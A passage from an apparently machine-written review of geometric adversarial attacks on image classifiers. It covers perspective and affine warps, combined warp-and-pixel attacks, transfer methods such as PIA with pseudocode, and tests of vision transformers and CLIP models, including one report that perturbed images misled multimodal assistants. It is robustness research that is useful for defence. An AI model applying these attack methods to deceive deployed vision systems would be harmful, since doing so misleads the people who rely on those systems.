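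The table shows accuracy in percent. For "equal factors", Naderi and colleagues set all three factors to the average of the values the attack had chosen on that network. For "random factors", they drew the factors at random. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and network | No attack | Equal factors | Random factors | Attack | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
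| MNIST, LeNet | 99.06 | 14.63 | 36.11 | 7.49 | 0.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-19 | 94.40 | 49.59 | 44.53 | 11.50 | 0.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 92.39 | 45.91 | 16.09 | 20.40 | 0.61 |
| SVHN, VGG-19 | 94.15 | 23.17 | 24.12 | 9.19 | 0.61 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.24 | 25.49 | 35.62 | 8.64 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 90.28 | 32.97 | 26.62 | 15.02 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.10 | 13.72 | 24.35 | 8.49 | 0.63 |
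| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 70.87 | 8.46 | 6.66 | 2.12 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 72.17 | 16.90 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 74.69 | 56.71 | 26.87 | 23.98 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 71.17 | 46.83 | 23.22 | 15.75 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 75.40 | 57.10 | 31.42 | 20.42 | 0.66 |

Average accuracy falls from 84.8% to 12.1%, so the published reduction of 73% is in percentage points. The attack also works without black margins. When Naderi and colleagues filled the gaps by extending the border pixels instead, accuracy under attack was about the same on ImageNet and slightly lower on SVHN.

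Two entries look like copying errors. The 14.63% for equal factors on MNIST and the 16.09% for random factors on Fashion-MNIST exactly match results that the appendix gives for three factors of 0.2. The Fashion-MNIST entry is the only case in which random factors beat the attack.

Naderi and colleagues compare their attack with the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues. Accuracy under their attack was 7.49% on MNIST, 20.40% on Fashion-MNIST and 8.49% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.02%, 46.73% and 2.80% under rotations and shifts. They conclude that their attack lowers accuracy by about 13 points more on average. But 26.02% and 2.80% are exactly the grid-search results that Engstrom and colleagues published for their own networks, so Naderi and colleagues probably copied them. If so, only the Fashion-MNIST comparison can have used the same network for both attacks, and even there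 the attack by Naderi and colleagues may shrink the image drastically, while rotations and shifts can't shrink it at all.

### What access the attack needs

Naderi and colleagues search for values of the three factors with Adam, a gradient method that uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to those factors. Computing these derivatives by backpropagation requires the classifier's weights, which makes the attack white-box under the definitions of NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Naderi and colleagues call it black-box, which they define as having access only to the model's output.

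With only three parameters, a real black-box version would be easy. An attacker who sees the classifier's confidence scores can estimate all three slopes from four queries, one at the current factors and one with each factor changed slightly. An attacker who sees only the predicted label could try nine values of each factor, for a total of 729 warps. NIST notes that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The discriminator belongs to the attacker, so it is not an obstacle.

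A grid would also help check the gradient search, which probably misses many damaging warps. The published learning rate starts at 0.001 and is divided by ten every 20 steps. If each step is one update of the factors, Adam can typically move a factor by only about 0.02 over the whole search, so either "step" means something else or the result depends largely on the starting point. The transfer tests also suggest that the search misses warps, since images made to fool the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 cut VGG-19's accuracy to 12.11%, while attacking VGG-19 directly cut it only to 15.02%.

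On ImageNet, Naderi and colleagues present transfer as evidence of a black-box threat. Images made for one network left the other two with 32% to 42% accuracy. In every case, however, random factors did more damage to the same target, leaving 23% to 31%, and they require no source network. (With extended borders instead of black ones, the published accuracy under random factors is 52% to 60%, so black margins may explain much of their effect.)

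Adversarial training is also hard to judge from the published tests. A LeNet trained on a mixture of original and attacked MNIST digits was 94.42% accurate on random warps with factors from 0.8 to 1, compared with 78.62% for a standard model. With factors from 0.6 to 1, the figures were 93.62% and 65.49%. Naderi and colleagues did not run the attack on the adversarially trained network. They also did not test training on random warps, which helped a great deal on MNIST in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

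### How much of the damage is perspective

Equal shrinking explains much of the 73-point drop. With all three factors at 1, the twelve networks average 73.9% accuracy, so the distortion built into the point pairs lowers accuracy by about 11 points. Setting all three factors to the attack's average lowers accuracy to 32.6% according to the main table, or to about 39% if interpolated from the appendix results for equal factors. Equal shrinking thus accounts for another 35 to 41 points. The remaining 21 to 27 come from choosing unequal factors for each image.

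Perspective accounts for only part of that remainder, because unequal factors also shift the picture and squeeze it more in one direction than another. Perspective may also account for some of the first 11 points, since a homography fitted to the six pairs is slightly tilted even when the factors are equal.

An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy would do better to set all three factors to 0.2 than to search for values. The networks then average 8.7% accuracy (reading a printed 130.9% as 13.09%), compared with 12.1% under the attack. On ImageNet, accuracy falls to between 1% and 2%. But the picture then fills only about a fortieth of the frame, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about robustness. Any result for this attack therefore depends on how much shrinking the discriminator permits.

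A cleaner test would attack with perspective and scale separately. *Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, 2021) did this in a study of 24 physical transformations, using the worst of 50 random draws of each. Perspective and affine warps were generally more damaging than the other geometric changes, which include scaling. The paper plots the separate accuracies as bars without printing the numbers, so it doesn't give the exact gap between perspective and scale. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 68.4% ordinary accuracy, the average accuracy under the eight geometric attacks appears to be 21.0%. (The paper's text gives 37.2% for ImageNet and 21.0% for a ten-class subset, but these figures appear to be swapped, since only the reverse agrees with the overall averages.) The ranking also depends on the range allowed for each transformation.

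Sehwag and colleagues had very limited success with gradient search. They plotted the loss on one image against a perspective parameter and found many peaks and dips, much like those Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation. This is another reason to suspect that Naderi and colleagues' search stops early.

Perspective-like distortion lowers accuracy even without a search for the worst case. *Möbius Transform for Mitigating Perspective Distortions in Representation Learning* (Chhipa, Chippa and colleagues, 2024) tests classifiers on ImageNet test images distorted as if seen from the left, right, top or bottom. Averaged over the four directions, accuracy fell from 71.59% to 57.62% for VGG-16, from 77.29% to 54.30% for Inception-v3 and from 77.37% to 65.51% for ResNet-101. These losses of 12 to 23 points are smaller than the 51 to 55 points lost under Naderi and colleagues' attack on the same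 designs. The distortions aren't true homographies, because a Möbius map preserves angles but can bend straight lines. Training on them raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the distorted images from about 64% to 73%, with no loss on the originals.

Newer models are still sensitive to both kinds of change. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models, which classify a picture by matching it with text. The study shrank objects by up to a factor of eight and filled the space around them with generated scenery to avoid black margins. One large model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 32.6% when the object was smaller and to 30.3% when another program redrew it from a new viewpoint, but only to 54.9% under rotations of up to 45°. The best model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 39.3% with smaller objects and 36.7% with new viewpoints. A redrawn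 view can contain drawing errors and show sides of the object that no homography could reveal, so the viewpoint result is only a rough guide to perspective warps. The scale result is more direct evidence that shrinking an object, without tilting it, is enough to cause a large drop. Liang and colleagues (2026) still described perspective as underexplored in adversarial attacks.

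## Warps combined with pixel perturbations

An attacker can warp an image and also change its pixel values. Sun and colleagues' attack combines an affine matrix with a flow field, but it only moves pixels, so it can't alter a patch of even colour. A small pixel perturbation can alter such a patch, but it has little effect at a sharp edge.

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, turn this into a theorem about flow fields. If an image has both flat and high-contrast areas, a small flow plus a small perturbation can produce images that neither can produce alone. The same reasoning applies to an affine warp that moves an edge. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet combined perturbations of up to 8/255, rotations of up to 7.5°, shifts of up to 3.2 pixels and flows of up to 1.6 pixels. At the same visible distortion, the combinations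 caused far more errors than the separate attacks. Jordan and colleagues estimated this distortion with measures such as LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the damage from rotations and shifts roughly adds to the damage from ℓ∞ perturbations. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate, and warps alone lower its accuracy by 20 points and perturbations alone by 30. Additive damage leaves 40%. If every image fooled by warps were also fooled by perturbations, and combining the attacks fooled no others, accuracy would stay at 60%. If the two vulnerabilities were independent, it would be about 47%. Additive damage therefore means that the two attacks mostly fool different images, or that some images fail only under the combination. This fits the earlier finding that training on pixel perturbations hardly protects a network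 against rotations. Accuracy can't fall below zero, however, and on the standard CIFAR-10 model, grid search over warps alone left almost no accuracy for a perturbation to remove.

### SdpAdv: networks that predict the warp and the perturbation

*Perturbations are not Enough* (2019) presents an attack called SdpAdv as the first to combine spatial distortion with perturbation, although Jordan and colleagues had posted theirs seven months earlier. Its design is different. Instead of searching afresh for each image, the attacker trains two small networks once. One looks at the image $x$ and outputs the six entries $\theta$ of an affine matrix. The other looks at the warped image $x_T$ and outputs a perturbation $\eta$:

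$$x_T = T_{\theta(x)}(x), \qquad x' = x_T + \eta(x_T)$$

Training raises the classifier's loss on $x'$ and penalises matrices far from the identity and perturbations above the limit $\varepsilon$. A discriminator also learns to distinguish $x'$ from $x_T$, which encourages natural-looking perturbations but does not constrain the warp. Once trained, the networks need a single pass per image. They attacked 100 digits in 0.06 seconds, while stAdv took more than ten minutes.

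Turning off the warp in SdpAdv leaves an existing attack called AdvGAN, and turning off the perturbation leaves only the affine warp. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of standard convolutional networks under each version. The last column shows their accuracy under ordinary PGD on the pixel values.

| Dataset | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Warp only | Perturbation only | Both | PGD on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
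| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.17 | 99.15 | 4.18 | 42.39 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 5.17 | 76.79 | 2.59 | 1.28 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 5.17 | 15.73 | 2.04 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 17.62 | 49.74 | 3.30 | 17.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 17.62 | 12.39 | 2.34 | 12.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 17.62 | 5.68 | 1.21 | 8.96 |

On MNIST at the smallest perturbation limit, the warp causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Fashion-MNIST at the same limit is a better test of the combination because the classifier keeps some accuracy under each part alone. If the two vulnerabilities were independent, 9.7% accuracy would remain under the combined attack. Only 3.30% remains, so the parts reinforce each other there. But the perturbation network is a weak attacker, so comparing SdpAdv with AdvGAN alone overstates the warp's value. At limits of 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, PGD without any warp is a stronger attack than the combination.

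The warps were also large. The published ℓ2 distance between original and warped digits averages 120.66 on MNIST, but the distance between 28×28 images with values from 0 to 1 can't exceed 28, so these are probably squared distances. On that scale, a typical digit is about 88 from an all-black image, and the rotation-and-shift attack in the same comparison moved digits by 71, so the learned warps must leave little overlap between the old and new strokes. The printed clipping rule may be partly responsible, because it stops a matrix entry from rising more than 0.3 above its identity value but not from falling more than 0.3 below it. The paper's only evidence that people still read the images correctly is a set of samples.

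The affine warp alone left lower accuracy than stAdv, a local attack, in three of four tests on standard networks. This may not show that global warps are stronger, because stAdv's MNIST images were only 13 from the originals in the same squared distance.

The warp was very effective against defences built for pixel perturbations. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image that a generator network can produce, and classifies that instead. A convolutional MNIST network with this protection kept 85.45% accuracy under PGD but only 4.76% under the affine warp. With Adv-Critic, another defence, accuracy was 23.65% under the warp alone and 25.36% under the warp and perturbation together. The combined attack could have matched the warp alone by setting the perturbation to zero, so its training evidently missed a better solution.

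### Colour changes with a small affine warp

*Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) replaces the free perturbation with a structured change of colour. Every pixel's red, green and blue values $p$ become $Ap + b$, where $A$ is a 3×3 matrix and $b$ a vector. To give the attack more freedom, the method sorts the pixels into 16 segments by colour and gives each segment its own $A$ and $b$, which together have 12 entries. (With one segment per pixel, this would be an ordinary pixel perturbation.) The attack starts from the original image, its mirror image or a copy rotated by a quarter turn, then uses gradients to adjust the colours and the six affine entries together.

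The search balances the classifier's error against SSIM, a similarity score that compares matching windows of two images and equals 1 for identical ones. SSIM falls quickly when anything moves, so the attack hardly uses the warp and works almost entirely by changing colours. On CIFAR-10, the affine matrix ends up 0.0046 from its starting point on average (the square root of the summed squared changes), compared with 0.1411 when the attack can use only a warp. In coordinates from −1 to 1, a change of 0.0046 moves no pixel by more than about an eighth of a pixel. The warp is even smaller on ImageNet.

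Chen and colleagues tested transfer by attacking one CIFAR-10 network and running the resulting images through another that they had trained from scratch on the same data. The second network was 68.56% accurate on the colour-plus-affine images and 82.78% accurate on images from Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. When the attacks had to make the wrong label's score exceed the right one's by 30, its accuracy fell to 29.44% on the colour-plus-affine images and about 71% on images from both pixel attacks.

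That is a big advantage, but the attacks didn't change the images by equal amounts. Even without the margin, the colour-plus-affine images had an ℓ2 distance of 3.73 from the originals, against 0.86 for Carlini and Wagner's. With the margin of 30, average SSIM fell from 0.96 to 0.77. Chen and colleagues also report no transfer for colour or warp alone, so the benefit can't be attributed to the warp.

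The starting position had a clearer effect. When the attack began from a quarter turn, the second network's accuracy was 25.22% even without a margin. Training on attacked quarter-turned images raised this to 71.44%. The quarter turn alone might explain much of the low accuracy, since the original classifier was trained without augmentation, but the published results don't include accuracy on quarter-turned images without the attack.

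### Warping copies to make a perturbation transfer

Warps also help in attacks on models whose weights the attacker can't see. The attacker computes a pixel perturbation on a model of their own, the surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target. Such perturbations tend to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. If the attacker computes each step on many warped copies of the image, the perturbation has to work on all of them, which often makes it work on other models too.

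The target model receives the original, unwarped image with a small change to each pixel, so the success rates of these methods measure the effect of the pixel perturbation. They are not evidence of how much harm a perspective warp would do by itself.

Liang and colleagues introduced a perspective version of this method, the Perspective-Invariant Attack (PIA), in August 2026. With their settings, it runs as follows:

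```
x_adv ← x,  m ← 0
repeat 10 times:
    for each of 20 copies:
        choose how many corners to draw independently:
            4, 3, 2 or 1, with probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1
        draw them, place the remaining corners, solve for the matrix
        warp x_adv and compute the surrogate's loss
        take the gradient with respect to the unwarped pixels
    G ← average of the 20 gradients
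    m ← m + G / (sum of the absolute values in G)
    x_adv ← x_adv + 2/255 · sign(m)
    clip x_adv to within 16/255 of x
```

The running total $m$ adds momentum, as in ManiFool. Because the warps are random, the method doesn't need a gradient search over matrix entries and avoids the local maxima that hinder warp attacks.

Moving all four corners independently gives a general perspective warp. If only three are independent, the fourth completes a parallelogram, so the warp is affine. Two opposite corners define a rectangle, which allows shifts and separate scaling of width and height. Moving all four corners by the same displacement translates the image. Each coordinate of a corner can move by up to 30% of the side length. This exceeds the 25% limit that guarantees a convex shape, so a rare draw can fold the image.

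A symmetrical case shows how the corners determine the matrix. In coordinates from −1 to 1 with $y$ pointing down, keep the bottom corners in place and move the top ones inwards, from $(\pm 1, -1)$ to $(\pm 0.8, -1)$. By symmetry, only four entries besides the fixed 1 can differ from zero:

$$x' = \frac{a_{11}x}{hy + 1}, \qquad y' = \frac{a_{22}y + a_{23}}{hy + 1}$$

The horizontal positions require $a_{11} = 0.8(1 - h)$ at the top and $a_{11} = 1 + h$ at the bottom, so $h = -1/9$ and $a_{11} = 8/9$. The vertical positions then give $a_{22} = 1$ and $a_{23} = -1/9$. The image centre moves up by a ninth of a unit because the top half looks further away and takes up less room. Without the symmetry, the program solves all eight equations at once.

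Liang and colleagues justify the mixture of warps by proving that four independently drawn corners form an exact parallelogram with a probability of about 0.000014 on a 299-pixel image. This is weaker support than it seems, because a near-parallelogram produces nearly the same picture as an exact one. Their experiment is better evidence. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the mixture fooled the targets 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for general perspective warps alone.

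### Gains over earlier transformations

The table compares PIA with two earlier methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. BSR (2024) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and slightly rotates them. SID (2025) resizes the image to several scales and blends in parts of it locally. PIA-Mix uses perspective warps for about half of the copies and SID for the rest. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over eight models, so here a higher number means a stronger attack.

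| Surrogate | BSR | SID | PIA | PIA-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.5 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 80.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 77.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 82.7 |

Each average includes the surrogate, which the attack fools every time. Without it, the averages in the first row are 73.8, 79.7, 80.5 and 83.5. PIA thus improves clearly on BSR but only slightly on SID, though it is faster, taking 0.74 seconds per image compared with 1.22 for SID. Mixing the two methods improves the average more than replacing one with the other.

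The perturbations also misled three multimodal models from 2024 (Qwen2-VL, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o). When asked for the main object in 100 pictures, the models were wrong 69% of the time with PIA and 66% with SID. The published table doesn't give error rates for unaltered pictures, so the models may have made some of these mistakes without the perturbations. Liang and colleagues tested no newer multimodal models.

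Liang and colleagues also varied the number of warp parameters, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The average success rate was 73.6% with translations, 75.2% with four parameters, 76.9% with affine warps and 80.7% with perspective warps. Setting the two perspective entries to zero in the perspective warps reduced their rate to 77.0%, so those entries account for nearly four points. Success rates fell beyond eight parameters. A warp controlled by nine movable points, with 18 parameters, stayed below 75% at its best setting, and a smoothed displacement of every pixel stayed below 70%. They suggest that bending straight lines makes the gradients less reliable. Local deformations are therefore worse than global warps for computing these perturbations, but these results don't establish which is the stronger attack on its own.

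### Tilting the picture instead of drawing corners

The first version of *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Block Stretch and Shrink* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, November 2025) cuts the image into blocks and randomly stretches some while shrinking others. A July 2026 revision added a perspective step called the projection operator.

This operator draws a tilt angle of up to 15° either way and the direction of the tilt axis, rather than drawing each corner independently, and keeps a virtual focal length fixed at 1.5. These values determine where all four corners go, and the program then solves for the matrix as PIA does. Every warp therefore corresponds to a flat picture tilted in front of a camera, which isn't true of most sets of independently drawn corners. The warps are also milder than PIA's. If the focal length is the camera's distance from the picture's centre, a 15° tilt moves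 a corner horizontally or vertically by at most about 14% of the picture's side length, less than half of PIA's limit. Liu and colleagues found that 30° worked well when they used the operator alone, but they halved the angle when combining it with the stretching, to avoid too much distortion.

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 21 copies per step for every method, stretching and tilting together fooled ten other models 88.7% of the time on average. The next best method reached 84.8%, and SID reached 77.2%. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, SID did slightly better, at 86.7% compared with 85.9% for stretching and tilting. These results don't separate the effect of the tilt from that of the stretching, so Liang and colleagues' test with the perspective entries set to zero still shows more clearly what perspective adds. The results also don't show whether a shared tilt is better than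 independent corners, because the two papers use different surrogates, targets and numbers of copies.

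## Vision transformers and CLIP models under affine changes

Most of the classifiers attacked so far were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches, typically a 14×14 grid of 16-pixel squares for a 224-pixel image, and turns each patch into a vector. Its attention layers then compare and mix these vectors. Attention does not use the order of its inputs, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a vector that marks each patch's place in the grid.

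A shift of exactly 16 pixels moves the content of each patch to a neighbouring patch position, where it gets a different positional encoding. A shift of 5 pixels also changes the content of each patch, because the patch borders now cut the image in different places. A rotation changes both the position and the content, by amounts that vary across the image.

CLIP models usually contain a ViT. They are trained on images paired with captions and classify a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of written labels.

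Tests of these newer models are either worst-case or average-case. A worst-case test tries several warps of each image and counts a failure if the model misclassifies any of them. An average-case test applies a warp chosen without using the model's output. Only worst-case tests measure the effect of an attack, and the two kinds of result can differ widely, as Engstrom and colleagues showed with random warps and grid searches.

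### Random affine search on four networks

In *IGAff*, Echim, Preda and colleagues (2025) attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and two transformers, a ViT and Swin Transformer V2, which computes attention within local windows. They used Caltech-256, Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes) and Tiny ImageNet (64-pixel photographs in 200 classes), and resized every picture to 224 pixels. Their two attacks need the loss on the correct label but no gradients.

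The affine transformation attack (ATA) draws a random rotation of up to 3°, a shift of up to 5% along each axis, a shear of up to 1° and a scale factor between 0.95 and 1.05. It applies seven such draws separately to the original image and keeps the one with the highest loss. Including the unwarped image, this takes eight queries per image. These warps are mild. The largest rotation moves a corner by about 8 pixels, and the largest shift moves the picture by 11 pixels along each axis.

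The affine genetic attack (AGA) starts with three copies and runs for seven generations, which takes 21 queries per image. In each generation, every copy has a 30% chance of being mutated with a random warp from the same ranges and noise that raises each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. There is also a 30% chance that two copies swap their top rows. The copy with the highest loss then replaces the other two.

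The table shows accuracy in percent for networks trained without attacked images.

| Dataset and network | No attack | ATA (warps) | AGA (warps and noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, ResNet-18 | 80.02 | 69.86 | 46.85 |
| Caltech-256, DenseNet-121 | 84.47 | 72.68 | 51.22 |
| Caltech-256, Swin V2 | 90.16 | 79.62 | 51.30 |
| Caltech-256, ViT | 89.41 | 86.01 | 62.39 |
| Food-101, ResNet-18 | 72.99 | 60.08 | 32.68 |
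| Food-101, DenseNet-121 | 78.59 | 65.05 | 36.38 |
| Food-101, Swin V2 | 82.70 | 72.83 | 36.31 |
| Food-101, ViT | 82.14 | 78.93 | 41.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70.96 | 52.65 | 27.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 75.20 | 57.03 | 29.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Swin V2 | 83.55 | 74.50 | 33.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT | 85.42 | 81.20 | 30.77 |

Under ATA, the convolutional networks lost 13% to 26% of their original accuracy, Swin V2 lost 11% to 12% and the ViT only 4% to 5%. Both transformers did better than both convolutional networks on every dataset. They also started from higher accuracy, so size and earlier training may matter as much as the architecture.

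ATA's results are probably close to average-case ones, although it is nominally a worst-case attack. As printed, the algorithm warps a whole batch of images, each with its own random values, and keeps or rejects the batch according to a single loss. In a batch of 32, the average loss varies less than a fifth as much as the loss on one image, so choosing the best of seven batches changes little. Raising the number of draws from one to ten increased the attack's success rate by only 0.5 to 4 points. Choosing the worst of the seven warps separately for each image would make the attack stronger without requiring more queries.

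### Separating the warps from the noise

Echim and colleagues conclude that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks unless trained on attacked images. They base this on AGA alone, and on the share of accuracy each model lost. On each dataset, a transformer lost the largest share, but only 1 to 3 points more than the worse convolutional network. Both transformers were at least as accurate under AGA as both convolutional networks on all three datasets.

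AGA doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because its warps also accumulate from one generation to the next. A rough calculation suggests the extra warping is modest. At least one of the three copies mutates in 66% of generations, so a run adds up to about 4.6 mutations on average. Their random rotations partly cancel and typically total about 4°, roughly twice the typical rotation in a single draw. Doubling a warp that lowered the ViT's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 4 points is unlikely to lower it by another 50 points.

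The noise accumulates across mutations because it only brightens pixels. Each mutation adds 0.05 to the average pixel value, so 4.6 mutations brighten the image by almost a quarter of the full range, except where pixels are already white. Each new warp also blurs the output of the last one. Echim and colleagues found that stronger noise made AGA more successful, especially against Swin V2, but left a separate study of the affine part to future work.

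Training on attacked images raised the ViT's accuracy under AGA on Tiny ImageNet from 30.77% to 71.94%, and ResNet-18's from 27.83% to 46.78%. Most of that gain may come from resistance to the noise. When ATA was used for both training and testing, the ViT improved only from 81.20% to 82.39%, though ResNet-18 improved from 52.65% to 60.72%.

Versions of the attacks that aim for a chosen label had little effect, lowering accuracy by at most 1.4% of its original value on three networks and 7.8% on Swin V2. This may be because the algorithm, as printed, keeps the candidate with the highest loss for the chosen label. That candidate is the least likely to receive the label, and it will often be the unwarped image.

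Echim and colleagues also compared their attacks with Square Attack, which adds square patches and stripes of noise, and Pixle, which rearranges pixels. On 12 pictures that Swin V2 had classified correctly, AGA succeeded 8 times, ATA 6, Square Attack 5 and Pixle 4. The paper gives no query budgets for Square Attack or Pixle. The 12 pictures also can't be typical, because Swin V2 lost only 12% of its accuracy to ATA on the full test set, which would correspond to one or two successes in 12.

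### A transformer built to tolerate small shifts

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) changes the network instead of its training images to reduce aliasing. When a network lowers the resolution, for example by keeping every second value, fine detail can turn into a false coarse pattern that changes when the image shifts by a pixel or less. The model therefore filters out detail that is too fine for the next resolution before each reduction. Its nonlinear functions create new fine detail, so the model raises the resolution before applying one and filters again before lowering it.

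Ordinary attention needs a change as well. Michaeli and Soudry use forms such as

$$Q\, f(K^\top V)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ have one row per patch and one column per feature, and $f$ can be any function of a matrix. Each column acts like a small image that shifts along with the input. An entry of $K^\top V$ multiplies two columns place by place and adds up the products. If both columns shift equally, and whatever leaves at one edge re-enters at the other, the sum stays the same. The output is then a fixed mixture of the columns of $Q$, so it simply shifts with the image. For shifts by a fraction of a pixel, the proof uses Fourier transforms: the shift multiplies both columns' transforms by the same phase factor, which cancels in the product.

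The final layers turn this output into a single vector that doesn't depend on the shift. The model has no positional encodings, which its convolutional layers seem to make unnecessary. Removing positional encodings from the original small network raised its ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

The next table gives worst-case ImageNet accuracy in percent. The attacker tries all 169 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts, either in whole-pixel steps up to 6 pixels or in half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels. XCiT is the transformer that Michaeli and Soudry modified. Adaptive sampling is an earlier remedy that chooses which values to keep according to the image's content.

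| Model | No attack | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| With adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Alias-free | 70.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| With adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The unmodified transformers lost 11 and 20 points to shifts of at most 2.7% of the image width. The alias-free versions lost less than one point on the whole-pixel grid and at most one on the half-pixel grid. Adaptive sampling protects completely against whole-pixel shifts, but its half-pixel results overstate its robustness. That model gives the same prediction for any two half-pixel shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 shifts amount to only four different tests.

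These shifts suit the design because the picture wraps around at the edges. Michaeli and Soudry ran two more realistic worst-case tests. One moved the crop window by up to 6 pixels, pushing some content out of the frame. The other shifted the picture by up to one pixel, in steps of a sixth of a pixel, with bilinear interpolation. The alias-free model kept the highest accuracy in both, ahead of XCiT with and without adaptive sampling, Swin, CvT (a transformer with convolutional layers) and a plain ViT. The plain ViT lost the most accuracy under the crop shifts but did better than unmodified XCiT, Swin and CvT under the fractional shifts.

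The protection increases the small model's training time from 69 hours to 487 on the same eight graphics cards. It also covers only two of the six affine coefficients, and the design has no equivalent mechanism for rotation, scaling or shear.

### Positional encodings and rotation

A standard ViT learns one fixed position vector for each place in the patch grid. In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) compared this encoding with one computed from the similarities between patches. They trained small four-layer transformers only on upright images and tested them on images rotated by fixed angles, so the results are average-case. The table shows accuracy in percent.

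| Dataset | Angle | Similarity-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows in four directions | 25° | 82.5 | 33.5 |
| Computer-drawn digits | 15° | 86.2 | 66.3 |
| Four simple shapes | 15° | 97.3 | 76.8 |
| Four simple shapes | 45° | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15° | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30° | 23.8 | 32.8 |

The similarity-based encoding did much better at small angles but fell behind at 45° on the shapes and at 30° on Fashion-MNIST. Some of its lead may be unrelated to rotation, because it was already 8 points ahead at 5° on Fashion-MNIST and the published results don't include upright test images.

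Santomauro and colleagues explain the advantage with a theorem that limits how much the similarity-based encoding can change under rotation. For small angles, the limit is proportional to the angle. The theorem doesn't fit the experiment well because it applies to rotations of the patches' feature vectors, whereas turning a picture moves content from patch to patch and changes what each patch contains. A learned encoding is also a fixed table that doesn't change when the picture turns, so instability can't be why it did worse.

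Positional encodings may reduce the accuracy a ViT loses to the blur that comes with a warp. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) found that a ViT without positional encodings lost about 30% of its accuracy when images were blurred, while a ViT with them lost 15% to 22%. Mannes did not test rotations or shifts.

### CLIP models on COVAR

To build their COVAR benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an editing program to place each object in 20 new backgrounds, such as a beach or a living room. They then applied eleven further changes to each of the resulting 33,000 pictures. The models had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

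All COVAR results are average-case, since the benchmark doesn't select changes by their effect on the model. For rotation, it turns each picture by one random angle of up to 45° in either direction. An image generator fills the empty corners, so black wedges can't cause errors. The table shows the average accuracy of the 18 models in percent, along with the accuracy of the weakest and strongest models. The weakest is always OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, and the strongest is always a much larger ViT-H that takes 378-pixel images.

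| Change | Average | ViT-B/32 | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 59.0 | 47.9 | 65.2 |
| Shift of up to 20% | 58.4 | 46.0 | 65.5 |
| Rotation of up to 45° | 51.3 | 30.1 | 61.7 |
| Upside down | 43.2 | 26.8 | 55.0 |
| Smaller object | 31.1 | 22.1 | 39.3 |
| New viewpoint | 29.7 | 21.8 | 36.7 |

(The paper's text gives 57.4% for this ViT-H under rotation, but its table assigns that figure to the 224-pixel version.)

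These models lost less than a point on average under random shifts of up to a fifth of the image. XCiT lost 11 to 20 points when an attacker chose the worst shift within a few pixels. The models and images differ, but the contrast shows that average-case results are a poor guide to performance under attack.

Patch size seems to affect robustness to rotation. The three models with 32-pixel patches lost 11 to 18 points, more than any of the others. OpenAI's model with 16-pixel patches lost 10 points, while its 32-pixel model in the same size class lost 18. Larger patches give a model fewer grid positions and less detail about where things are within each patch.

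Accuracy drops for smaller objects partly because of the background. For most models, shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues traced to the background, while rotation left that share almost unchanged. In one example, a shrunken elephant on a railway track was classified as a "freight car". An affine attack that shrinks the whole picture and fills the margin with black would not add such misleading clues, so it might reduce accuracy less than the COVAR results suggest, or cause different kinds of errors.

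### Changed answers in vision-language models

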